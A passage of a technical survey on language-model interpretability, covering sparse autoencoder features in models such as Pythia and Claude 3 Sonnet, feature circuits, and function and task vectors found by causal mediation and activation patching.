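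They measured success by the *KL divergence* between the patched model's predictions and its predictions on the Vanessa sentence, which is zero when the two match. An algorithm called Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) ranked the features by usefulness, averaging over 50 test items, and they patched the first one, then the first two, and so on. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, dictionary features reached a given KL divergence with fewer patches and smaller changes to the activations than PCA directions did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. However, even with many features patched, the sparsest dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target, because they had captured less of the activation.

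This is good evidence that sparse features isolate the information about a name more tightly than PCA does. But PCA is a weak baseline, because there is no reason to expect a model to store names along the directions of greatest variance. The test also doesn't require the patched features to mean anything in particular.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, set a harder standard on the same task. They built a dictionary from the answer. Every sentence in the task has three attributes: who receives the object, whose name appears twice, and which name comes first. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had shown that its attention heads use exactly these. For each value of each attribute, Makelov and colleagues computed a vector by averaging. With $a$ for the activation and IO for the indirect object, the vector for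 "Mary receives it" is

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb E[a\mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}]-\mathbb E[a].$$

To change the recipient from John to Mary, the researchers added $u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{IO}=\text{John}}$ to the activation. An autoencoder had to make the same change by removing one feature and adding another. The edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the real activation from the changed sentence.

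Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the activation each edit removed as well as how accurate it was, because an edit can be accurate even if the autoencoder hasn't separated the three attributes. For example, an autoencoder might have a separate feature for every combination of attributes, so that swapping one feature for another overwrites all three at once.

Autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty on sentences from the task produced reconstructions that preserved the model's ability to do the task, but edits made with them were markedly worse than edits made with the averaged vectors. Gated and TopK autoencoders came close to the averaged vectors, most clearly when features were chosen without regard to their apparent meaning. L1 autoencoders trained on general web text did worse at both preserving the model's ability to do the task and editing.

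Cunningham and colleagues had used autoencoders of that last kind. The two experiments used different models and locations (residual stream versus attention heads), so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that an autoencoder can separate the attributes of a task, but that how well it does so depends heavily on its design and training text. The averaged vectors have an unfair advantage because computing them requires knowing the attributes in advance. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the attributes is hard outside tasks built from sentence templates.

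### One feature at a time

Cunningham and colleagues' third kind of evidence comes from individual features. One responds mostly to apostrophes, and weakly to other punctuation. They ablated it by lowering the activation along its direction just enough to switch the feature off. About 12,000 logits fell at least slightly, and the one that fell most was for "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's" or "Dave's". Other features covered the apostrophes in "I'll", "don't" and "O'Brien".

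The effect of removing this feature is consistent with the text that activates it, but the example is hand-picked. The researchers looked for apostrophe features by checking which features were most active on an apostrophe in a test sentence, and skipped two that responded more strongly before choosing this one. They also worked backwards from the closing-parenthesis feature, ablating features in earlier layers to see which ones it depended on, and built a small tree of causes.

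### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

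"Scaling Monosemanticity" used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 texts for each of four features with simple interpretations, including the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The ratings ran from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Texts that strongly activated a feature matched its description, but the match was looser when the activation was weak. For example, the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The paper found no reliable way to measure how often a feature is active when its concept is present, so a feature can have an accurate description and still miss many mentions of its concept.

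A more abstract feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responds to errors in code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When the researchers gave the model correct code and held the feature at three times its maximum, the model predicted an error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the feature to a large negative value, it predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. Together, these opposite effects are better evidence that the model uses the feature than either would be alone, although both values lie outside the feature's normal range.

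Another feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. The researchers held it at five times its maximum activation while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model's output described the function as adding the numbers and gave the answer 3. The researchers compared this feature to a function vector because it seems to represent an operation.

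Striking examples are weak evidence about the rest of a dictionary, so the team also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. The features had higher automated scores on average. They also weren't simply copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Coverage was much weaker. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that occurred more often in the training text were more likely to have their own feature. The team estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model can still represent such a concept by combining more general features.

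The same work gives an early sign that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its importance. The prompt was "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", and the model had to give "Sacramento" a higher probability than "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are plausible steps towards the answer. But the Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

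Ablating every feature separately is slow, so the team used a shortcut called *attribution*. If $g$ is the gradient of the difference between the two logits with respect to the activation, the estimated effect of feature $i$ is

$$(g\cdot f_i)\,c_i,$$

where $f_i$ is its decoder direction and $c_i$ its coefficient. A feature with a large coefficient gets a low attribution if moving along its direction barely changes the answer. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also in the top ten by ablation. The team described the example as somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts the method found mostly features of the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

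### Circuits of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) extended this shortcut to whole computations. They trained autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M. One test was subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". They estimated how much the model's preference between the verbs would change if a feature took its value from the other sentence. To make the estimates more accurate, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They kept the features with large effects and the connections between them, which together form a *circuit*.

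The autoencoders did not capture everything, and the missing part accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept this error as an extra component at each location. To test a circuit $C$, they set every component outside it to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ measures the model's preference for one verb form over the other, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component set to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit accounts for all the behaviour.

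Fewer than 100 components explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison is biased towards the features, because an error component counts as one component but is a vector of 512 numbers and can carry a lot of unexplained information. When the researchers removed the errors in the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed. Their most detailed case study concerned sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". The circuit had 86 components, few enough to annotate by hand, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning that it explained about a fifth of the behaviour.

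Their bias test is more persuasive because it uses the descriptions for a practical task. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. On a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender far more often than their profession.

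The researchers found 67 features in the classifier's circuit. After reading the texts that activated each feature and looking at the tokens it affected, they judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero. They used no labelled examples in which gender would have predicted the wrong profession.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Match with gender (%) | Profession, worst group (%) |
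|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using the balanced set | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy for whichever of the four groups, such as male nurses, the classifier got wrong most often. Removing hand-picked features and retraining on the same biased data did almost as well as training on balanced data. Picking the features by hand also gave the same overall accuracy as using the balanced labels to choose which 55 to remove. Marks and colleagues could not try the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret very few of them.

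Profession and gender always changed together in the training data, as goal and framing can in a set of prompts. Readable features let a person separate profession from gender. However, the test involved only one small model and two professions, and the circuit was small enough for a person to read every feature.

### What activates a feature and what it does

A feature's description usually comes from the texts that activate it, and only the encoder determines which texts those are. But the feature's effect depends on its decoder direction and on the model's later layers.

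*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines toy models whose true features are known. In these models, a decoder direction can match a true feature exactly even though the encoder never activates it when that feature is present. Comparing directions would count this as a success, but ablating the learned feature would change nothing.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) describe features using only the weights, not text. They compare the encoder direction with the model's vector for each input token to estimate which tokens activate the feature. They multiply the decoder direction by the final matrix that produces logits to estimate which tokens the feature promotes. They call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning, and if its scores concentrate on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes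 "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

On the output side, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model passed. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. A feature that fails may still have a meaning, since a small cluster of tokens cannot express every concept. The difference between the input and output sides is more informative than these percentages. In Llama 3.1 8B, many early features match input tokens, but almost none match output tokens. The pattern reverses in the last layer, where over half match output tokens and almost none match input tokens. A description based on activating text suits the early features much better than those in the last layer.

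To check these predictions, they ablated semantic features and measured how much the logit of each feature's top token changed. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size on the same text.

Some features work through attention instead. An attention head weights the tokens it can see by comparing a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each of them. A feature's decoder direction can alter either vector, and so change which tokens the next layer takes information from. Liu and Deng predicted from the weights which features would do this. Removing the features that act on queries changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much, at the median, as removing matched features did. For features that act on keys, the change was 9 to 37 times as large. Neither the texts that activate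 such a feature nor the tokens it promotes would reveal this role.

A feature like this may also affect the output differently in every prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by removing the same feature from Gemma 2 2B's activations on many prompts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. Removing feature $j$ changes the activation at that layer by $-c_jf_j$, which has the same direction in every prompt. The changes in the logits can differ in direction, because later layers combine the activation with everything else in the prompt.

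They distinguish two kinds of feature. *Value-like* features concern stored information, such as the country a city is in. *Pointer-like* features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that came after it. Suppose a feature helps with copying, and removing it lowers the logit of the word the model should copy by 1 and changes no other logit. If we list the logits of "apple" and "car" in that order, the change is $(-1,0)$ when the model should copy "apple" and $(0,-1)$ when it should copy "car". These changes are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, although the feature did the same job both times.

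Hoang and colleagues looked for pointer-like features by selecting those active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a list and give the label the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine of the selected features of a TopK autoencoder cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But across four tasks and three types of autoencoder, only 3 of the 239 selected features changed the logits in one consistent direction. Another three had effects confined to a few dimensions, and the rest showed no stable pattern.

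Value-like features were more orderly, but a single direction was also rare among them. Of those with enough data, 5 of 7,715 features in the ReLU autoencoder had one, as did 14 of 1,167 in the TopK autoencoder and 6 of 1,750 in a Matryoshka autoencoder. Between 14% and 36% showed some low-dimensional structure, usually spread over several directions. For instance, removing a "France" feature might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

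These results come from one layer of one model, and the counts depend on the cut-offs that Hoang and colleagues chose. A feature without a consistent effect on particular words may still be useful. For example, it may reliably make the model copy text, even though the copied words vary. A test for such a feature would have to measure whether the model performs the task rather than which words become more likely.

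## How does causal tracing extract a function vector?

To find a function vector, a researcher first chooses a task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. In this *in-context learning*, the model's weights stay the same and only the examples indicate the task. The paper's method for finding the attention heads that carry a task comes from earlier work on cause and effect in medicine and law.

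### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that a drug gives some patients headaches, that these patients take aspirin, and that aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug then acts partly through aspirin, the *mediator*, and partly without it. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined the part that goes through the mediator with a thought experiment. Withhold the drug from a patient, but give them as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Any change in their health must come from the extra aspirin. If $x$ stands for the drug, $x^*$ for no drug, $Z$ for aspirin and $Y$ for health, the *natural indirect effect* is

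$$\mathrm{NIE}=\mathbb E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}]-\mathbb E[Y_{x^*}],$$

where $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin that the patient would take with the drug. The *natural direct effect* is the change from giving the drug while holding aspirin at the amount the patient takes without it. *Causal mediation analysis* is the study of effects like these.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they may not in a nonlinear one. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug without aspirin does nothing for this patient, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin without the drug also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the two together cure the disease. Similarly, patching one component at a time misses pairs of components that have an effect only together.

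These effects are hard to measure in people because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But a researcher can run a language model twice and copy values from one run to the other, which is called activation patching. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) used this method to study gender bias. In its worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14-1$, or about 93. To measure one neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave that neuron the value it has when the sentence contains "man".

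They studied attention heads in a similar way, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%. This suggests that scoring heads one at a time may work, though the evidence comes from a single kind of bias.

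### Tracing a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used mediation analysis to find where a model recalls facts, and called their version *causal tracing*. They started from a damaged sentence and looked for the values that would repair it, whereas Vig and colleagues had started from an ordinary sentence and inserted values from an edited one.

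Their method takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the first vectors of the tokens that name the subject, so the model usually loses the answer. In the third run the noise stays, but one activation takes the value it had in the clean run. With $P$ for the probability of "Seattle",

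$$\mathrm{TE}=P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}},\qquad \mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}.$$

On 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, which is where Todd and colleagues looked.

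### From ten examples to one vector

Todd and colleagues began with prompts that demonstrate a task $t$. Each contains ten input-output pairs and a query:

$$p=[(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{10},y_{10}),x_q].$$

A prompt for antonyms might pair "hot" with "cold" and "early" with "late", then give "big" as the query, with "small" as the right answer. In the standard layout, "Q:" precedes each input and "A:" precedes each output. The researchers kept only prompts on which the model ranked the right answer first.

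They ran the model on 100 of these prompts and recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream at the last token. They considered only heads because a transformer has no other component that moves information between tokens, and the examples come earlier in the prompt than the point where the model must answer. They then averaged each head's output over the prompts. If $a_j(p_k)$ is the output of head $j$ on the $k$-th prompt, its average for the task is

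$$\bar a_j^{\,t}=\frac{a_j(p_1)+a_j(p_2)+\dots+a_j(p_{100})}{100}.$$

Averaging a head's outputs keeps what they have in common and cancels much of what depends on the query. Suppose the output is $(2,1)$ when the query is "big" and $(2,-1)$ when it is "tall". The average is $(2,0)$, which contains nothing specific to either word.

Next they corrupted the prompts by shuffling the outputs, so that "hot" might go with "late" and "early" with "cold". The layout and the words stay the same, but the pairs no longer demonstrate a rule. While the model processed a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with that head's average from the correct prompts. The *causal indirect effect* (CIE) is how much this raises the probability of the right answer:

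$$\mathrm{CIE}_j(\tilde p)=P_{\text{head }j\text{ restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}},$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the right answer after $\tilde p$. The *average indirect effect* (AIE) is the mean over corrupted prompts and tasks. With $m$ tasks and $n$ corrupted prompts for each, it is

$$\mathrm{AIE}_j=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{CIE}_j(\tilde p_{t,k}).$$

Suppose a toy model has two heads and gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 on a single corrupted prompt. Restoring head A raises the probability to 0.35, and restoring head B raises it to 0.12. The effects are 0.25 and 0.02, so a researcher who wants one head keeps A. The function vector is then A's average output on correct prompts, which might be $(2,0)$.

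Effects in real models are much smaller. The highest AIE of any head was about 0.053 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and about 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. No single head carries the whole task, so Todd and colleagues kept several. In GPT-J they used the top 10 of 448, because accuracy on most tasks had begun to level off by then. They scaled the number up for larger models, to 100 of 5,120 heads in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the chosen heads' average outputs:

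$$v_t=\sum_{j\in\mathcal A}\bar a_j^{\,t}.$$

The set $\mathcal A$ is the same for every task in a given model, and only the averages change. To test a function vector, the researchers added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). The chosen heads are in different layers, but they all write to the same stream, so their outputs can be summed and inserted at one point. Adding each head's average at its own layer instead worked about as well on most tasks.

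All four works use the idea of an indirect effect, but they hold different things fixed and measure different changes.

| Work | Input during the test | Value given to the mediator | Measure of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | No drug | Aspirin the same patient would take with the drug | Difference in health |
| Vig and colleagues | Original sentence ("nurse") | Its value in the edited sentence ("man") | Proportional change in the ratio of "he" to "she" |
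| Meng and colleagues | Sentence with noise | Its value in the same sentence without noise | Difference in probability |
| Todd and colleagues | Shuffled examples | Its average over many prompts with correct examples | Difference in probability |

Most importantly, Todd and colleagues' test sets a head's output to its average over prompts with other queries, whereas Pearl's patient receives the aspirin that that patient would have taken. A head therefore scores well only if it contributes something common to prompts for the task. A head that matters because it processes the particular word "big" would score low.

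### How well the vector works

Todd and colleagues concentrated on six tasks: finding antonyms, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, changing a verb from present to past, and making a singular noun plural. They added each vector to prompts with shuffled examples and to *zero-shot* prompts, which contain the query but no examples. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tasks.

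| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples (%) | Zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-J | Average activation of the layer | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | None | 32.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Function vector | 90.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 52.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5 | 83.8 |

These figures include only test items that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. The 57.5% is therefore the share of GPT-J's in-context ability that one vector reproduces, rather than its accuracy on every word in the dataset. Without this filter, GPT-J's results fell slightly on a few tasks and otherwise stayed about the same.

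The zero-shot column is the harder test, because shuffled prompts still show the model what kind of word to produce. GPT-J gets 39.1% right on shuffled prompts without an added vector. Adding the average activation of the whole layer works well on shuffled prompts but almost fails on zero-shot ones. The comparison understates the average activation a little, because both vectors were added at layer 9. For antonyms alone, the average activation reached 24.3% when added at layer 12, though the function vector still did better.

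Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In a separate zero-shot test, GPT-J with the function vector added scored 83.2% on capitals but only 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot averages were 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on finding synonyms, judging the sentiment of a film review, or naming an athlete's sport.

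Todd and colleagues also tested the vectors in ordinary sentences, adding the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. They counted a success if the right word appeared within the first few tokens, usually five. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it. Across five sentence templates, the antonym vector scored 46.0% to 67.7%. Even with a template that called for a synonym, the model gave an antonym 52.7% of the time, continuing "erroneous" with "correct", for example.

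The French vector scored between 19.0% and 51.2% on the same templates. Its examples were all single-word translations, but its effect sometimes went further. After translating "link" as "lien", for instance, the model kept writing in French. The vector therefore also contains something more general about the language of the output.

### Choosing the heads

A high AIE doesn't establish that the model needs a head when the examples are intact. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on 26 tasks with Todd and colleagues' method, then replaced the top heads' outputs with averages while the model did 19 other tasks. Accuracy with ten examples fell much further than when they replaced the outputs of random heads, and the drop was greater in larger models. Because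 the scoring and test tasks were different, this is good evidence that models depend on a set of heads shared across tasks.

Choosing the heads with the highest scores leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested whether three Pythia models could infer a rule about pairs of numbers, such as "A if the sum is more than 7, otherwise B". Among the heads that respond to the examples' labels, some supported the right label and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

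In one of those combinations, removing the supporting heads lowered the right label's advantage by 0.25 in log probability, and removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both sets changed almost nothing, so someone who tested the heads only as a group would have concluded that none of them mattered. However, the model in that case was barely better than chance, at 54.6% with two possible answers, so the heads could play different roles in a model that does the task well.

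The same suppressing heads, as a group, supported the right answer on antonyms. Averaging a head's score over tasks can hide such effects, because a head that helps with some tasks and hinders others can average near zero and drop out of $\mathcal A$. However, Todd and colleagues found that the important heads in GPT-J were fairly consistent across tasks, which limits the problem for the tasks they used.

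Later researchers have scored and selected heads differently. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) measures effects in log probabilities. On that scale, a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts for more than four times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.52, whereas Todd and colleagues' measure treats them as equal. The paper also keeps only heads whose measured effect exceeds a threshold, rather than a fixed number of heads. It sets the threshold by randomly flipping the signs of the measured effects many times.

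Other papers apply the original method to new kinds of data. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) uses it on relations between objects in pictures. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the attention heads once, on a simple task, then recomputes only their average outputs for each language.

The original search takes about 200,000 runs for GPT-J, because each of the 448 heads needs its own run on each of 25 corrupted prompts for each of 18 tasks. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) avoid most of these runs in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They first compute how much a head attends, on average over a large body of text, from one kind of token to another. They use these averages to predict what the head would normally add in a given prompt. The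 heads that depart furthest from the prediction are doing something specific to that prompt, such as identifying a task from its examples. Function vectors built from these departures transferred tasks about as accurately as vectors from heads chosen by causal mediation, and the selection took a single forward pass.

### A trigger for later computation

Todd and colleagues argue that a function vector triggers a computation in later layers, rather than simply pushing the activation towards the right sort of answer. One reason is that the vectors stop working when added late. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy drops sharply when the vector is added after layer 48 of 80. Since layers only add to the residual stream, a vector that already pointed to the answer should work just as well near the end. The drop suggests that later layers have to act on the vector first.

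By itself, this would also fit a weak push that later layers merely amplify. Antonyms provide a second argument. Suppose one fixed offset $v$ turned the vector for any word into the vector for its opposite. Then

$$w_{\text{big}}+v=w_{\text{small}}\quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{small}}+v=w_{\text{big}},$$

which together give $2v=0$. The offset would have to be zero, and "big" and "small" would be the same word. Word-vector arithmetic of the "king" and "queen" kind therefore cannot explain the antonym vector. The same applies to any task that goes round in a circle. With a vector for "next item", GPT-J answered "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z".

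Researchers can also decode a function vector into tokens with the model's final matrix, as Liu and Deng did for dictionary features. These tokens often show what kind of output the task requires. In GPT-J, the plural vector decodes to "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", and the vector for capitals to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector gives words that suggest reversal, such as "negate" and "destroy", but the French vector gives meaningless fragments.

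To test whether these words explain the effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decoded to nearly the same probabilities for the top 100 tokens. On zero-shot antonyms, the new vector scored 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. On capitals, the scores were 58.1% and 83.2%. Matching the top words therefore reproduces only part of the vector's effect, and a smaller part when the answers have little in common with each other.

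They also built vectors to match the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens. These recovered most of the effect for French (42.0% against 44.7%) but little of it for capitals (29.0%). The remaining gaps don't prove that the original vector contains information missing from its decoded probabilities. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the vector has entries, so a perfect match would determine the vector almost completely, apart from its length. The gaps may therefore come from small mismatches or from a vector of the wrong length.

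The vector's effect on the output is more convincing evidence. With "South Africa" as the query, the capitals vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7. It raised "London" by only 1.3 and "Moscow" by 1.1, although both are among the vector's top decoded words. A vector that promoted the same capitals for every query would not favour South Africa's. The vector also promoted the first parts of "Johannesburg" and "Durban", which are not capitals, so its effect was less precise than the task's name suggests.

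### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it might be possible to build a new task from the parts of others. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item (Italy), copying the last item (France) and giving the capital of the first item (Rome). They then computed

$$v^*_{\text{last, capital}}=v_{\text{last, copy}}+v_{\text{first, capital}}-v_{\text{first, copy}},$$

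in the hope that it would make the model answer "Paris". This would work if each vector were the sum of one part for choosing the item and one part for what to do with it. The "first" and "copy" parts would cancel, leaving "last" and "capital".

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, with a function vector extracted from the combined task itself, and with the composed vector. It includes items the model got wrong with ten examples.

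| Task on the last item | Ten examples (%) | Vector from the task itself (%) | Composed vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32 | 15 | 60 |
| Capitalise its first letter | 75 | 76 | 95 |
| Capitalise | 91 | 64 | 76 |
| Change present to past | 89 | 18 | 29 |
| Translate into French | 45 | 16 | 6 |
| Give the antonym | 25 | 2 | 7 |

For capitals, the composed vector did almost twice as well as ten examples, even though it was made without any examples of the combined task. But this result depends on the model. In Llama 2 13B, the composed vector scored 37% on capitals and the vector from the task itself scored 73%. In the 70B model, they scored 94% and 91%. Composition failed for translation in all three models, where the composed vector scored at most 17%. Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when choosing a word and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms.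 On that reading, position and operation can be added together for some tasks in some models, but there is no way yet to predict which.

### Task vectors

Working independently at the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result without selecting any heads. They used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the answer is "Yellow". Their hypothesis was that the model handles such a prompt in two stages. The earlier layers compress the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and the later layers apply $\theta$ to the query $x$ without going back to the examples:

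$$T([S,x])=f(x;\theta),\qquad \theta=\mathcal A(S).$$

Here $T$ is the whole model, $\mathcal A$ is the first stage (unrelated to the set of heads above) and $f$ the second.

To test this, they had to stop the query from influencing $\theta$ and the examples from influencing $f$. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the activation at the final arrow in one middle layer as the *task vector*. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the task vector. The later layers could still get information about "Corn" through attention, but they could get information about the examples only through the task vector.

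Across 18 tasks and seven models, using a task vector in place of the examples kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. With neither, the models reached only 10 to 20%. The vectors were also fairly stable. When Hendel and colleagues varied the examples and the dummy query, vectors for the same task stayed closer to each other than to those for other tasks.

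In another test, the researchers left examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the task vector for a different task. When the examples changed present-tense verbs to past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The model therefore relied mainly on the task vector, even when the prompt contained conflicting examples.

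This differs from the 9.5% that Todd and colleagues got from the average activation of a layer, even though both groups studied GPT-J and used the whole activation rather than selected heads. Todd and colleagues added their vector to the activation that the model had computed for the bare query, while Hendel and colleagues replaced that activation. Hendel and colleagues also searched for the best layer, whereas Todd and colleagues fixed the layer in advance for this comparison. These differences probably explain much of the gap, though the tasks differed too. The low score is therefore weak evidence that a whole activation represents the task poorly. It does suggest that an activation contains other material that interferes when added to a new prompt, and that selecting heads removes some of that material.

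Hendel and colleagues tested only simple tasks with one-token answers and did not explain how a model forms or uses a task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the model forms the vector as a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

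## Does a function vector encode the task or the way it was asked?

Todd and colleagues extracted every function vector from prompts in the same "Q:" and "A:" layout. To test whether the vectors worked only in that layout, they wrote 20 other templates with different labels and separators, and added the same vectors to GPT-J on prompts in those templates. Across the six main tasks, the vectors raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0% zero-shot and from 32.3% to 76.2% with shuffled examples. In the original layout, accuracy with the vectors was 57.5% zero-shot and 90.8% with shuffled examples, so they kept most, but not all, of their effect in the new layouts.

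This experiment tests where a vector works, but not whether it encodes only the task, because all the vectors came from prompts with the same layout. To test that, a researcher has to extract a second vector from prompts that ask for the same task in another form and compare the two.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven. Each vector was the average activation on prompts with examples minus the average on prompts without them, rather than a sum of attention-head outputs.

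The vectors transferred well to other templates. In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors scored 73.8% on their own template and 74.4% on the others. Past-tense vectors fell from 89.2% to 79.3%, and translation into Spanish had the largest drop, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Whether the two templates were in the same style made no measurable difference. The test is easy, though, because every template names the task or hints at it, so the vector only has to help the model do a task the prompt already indicates.

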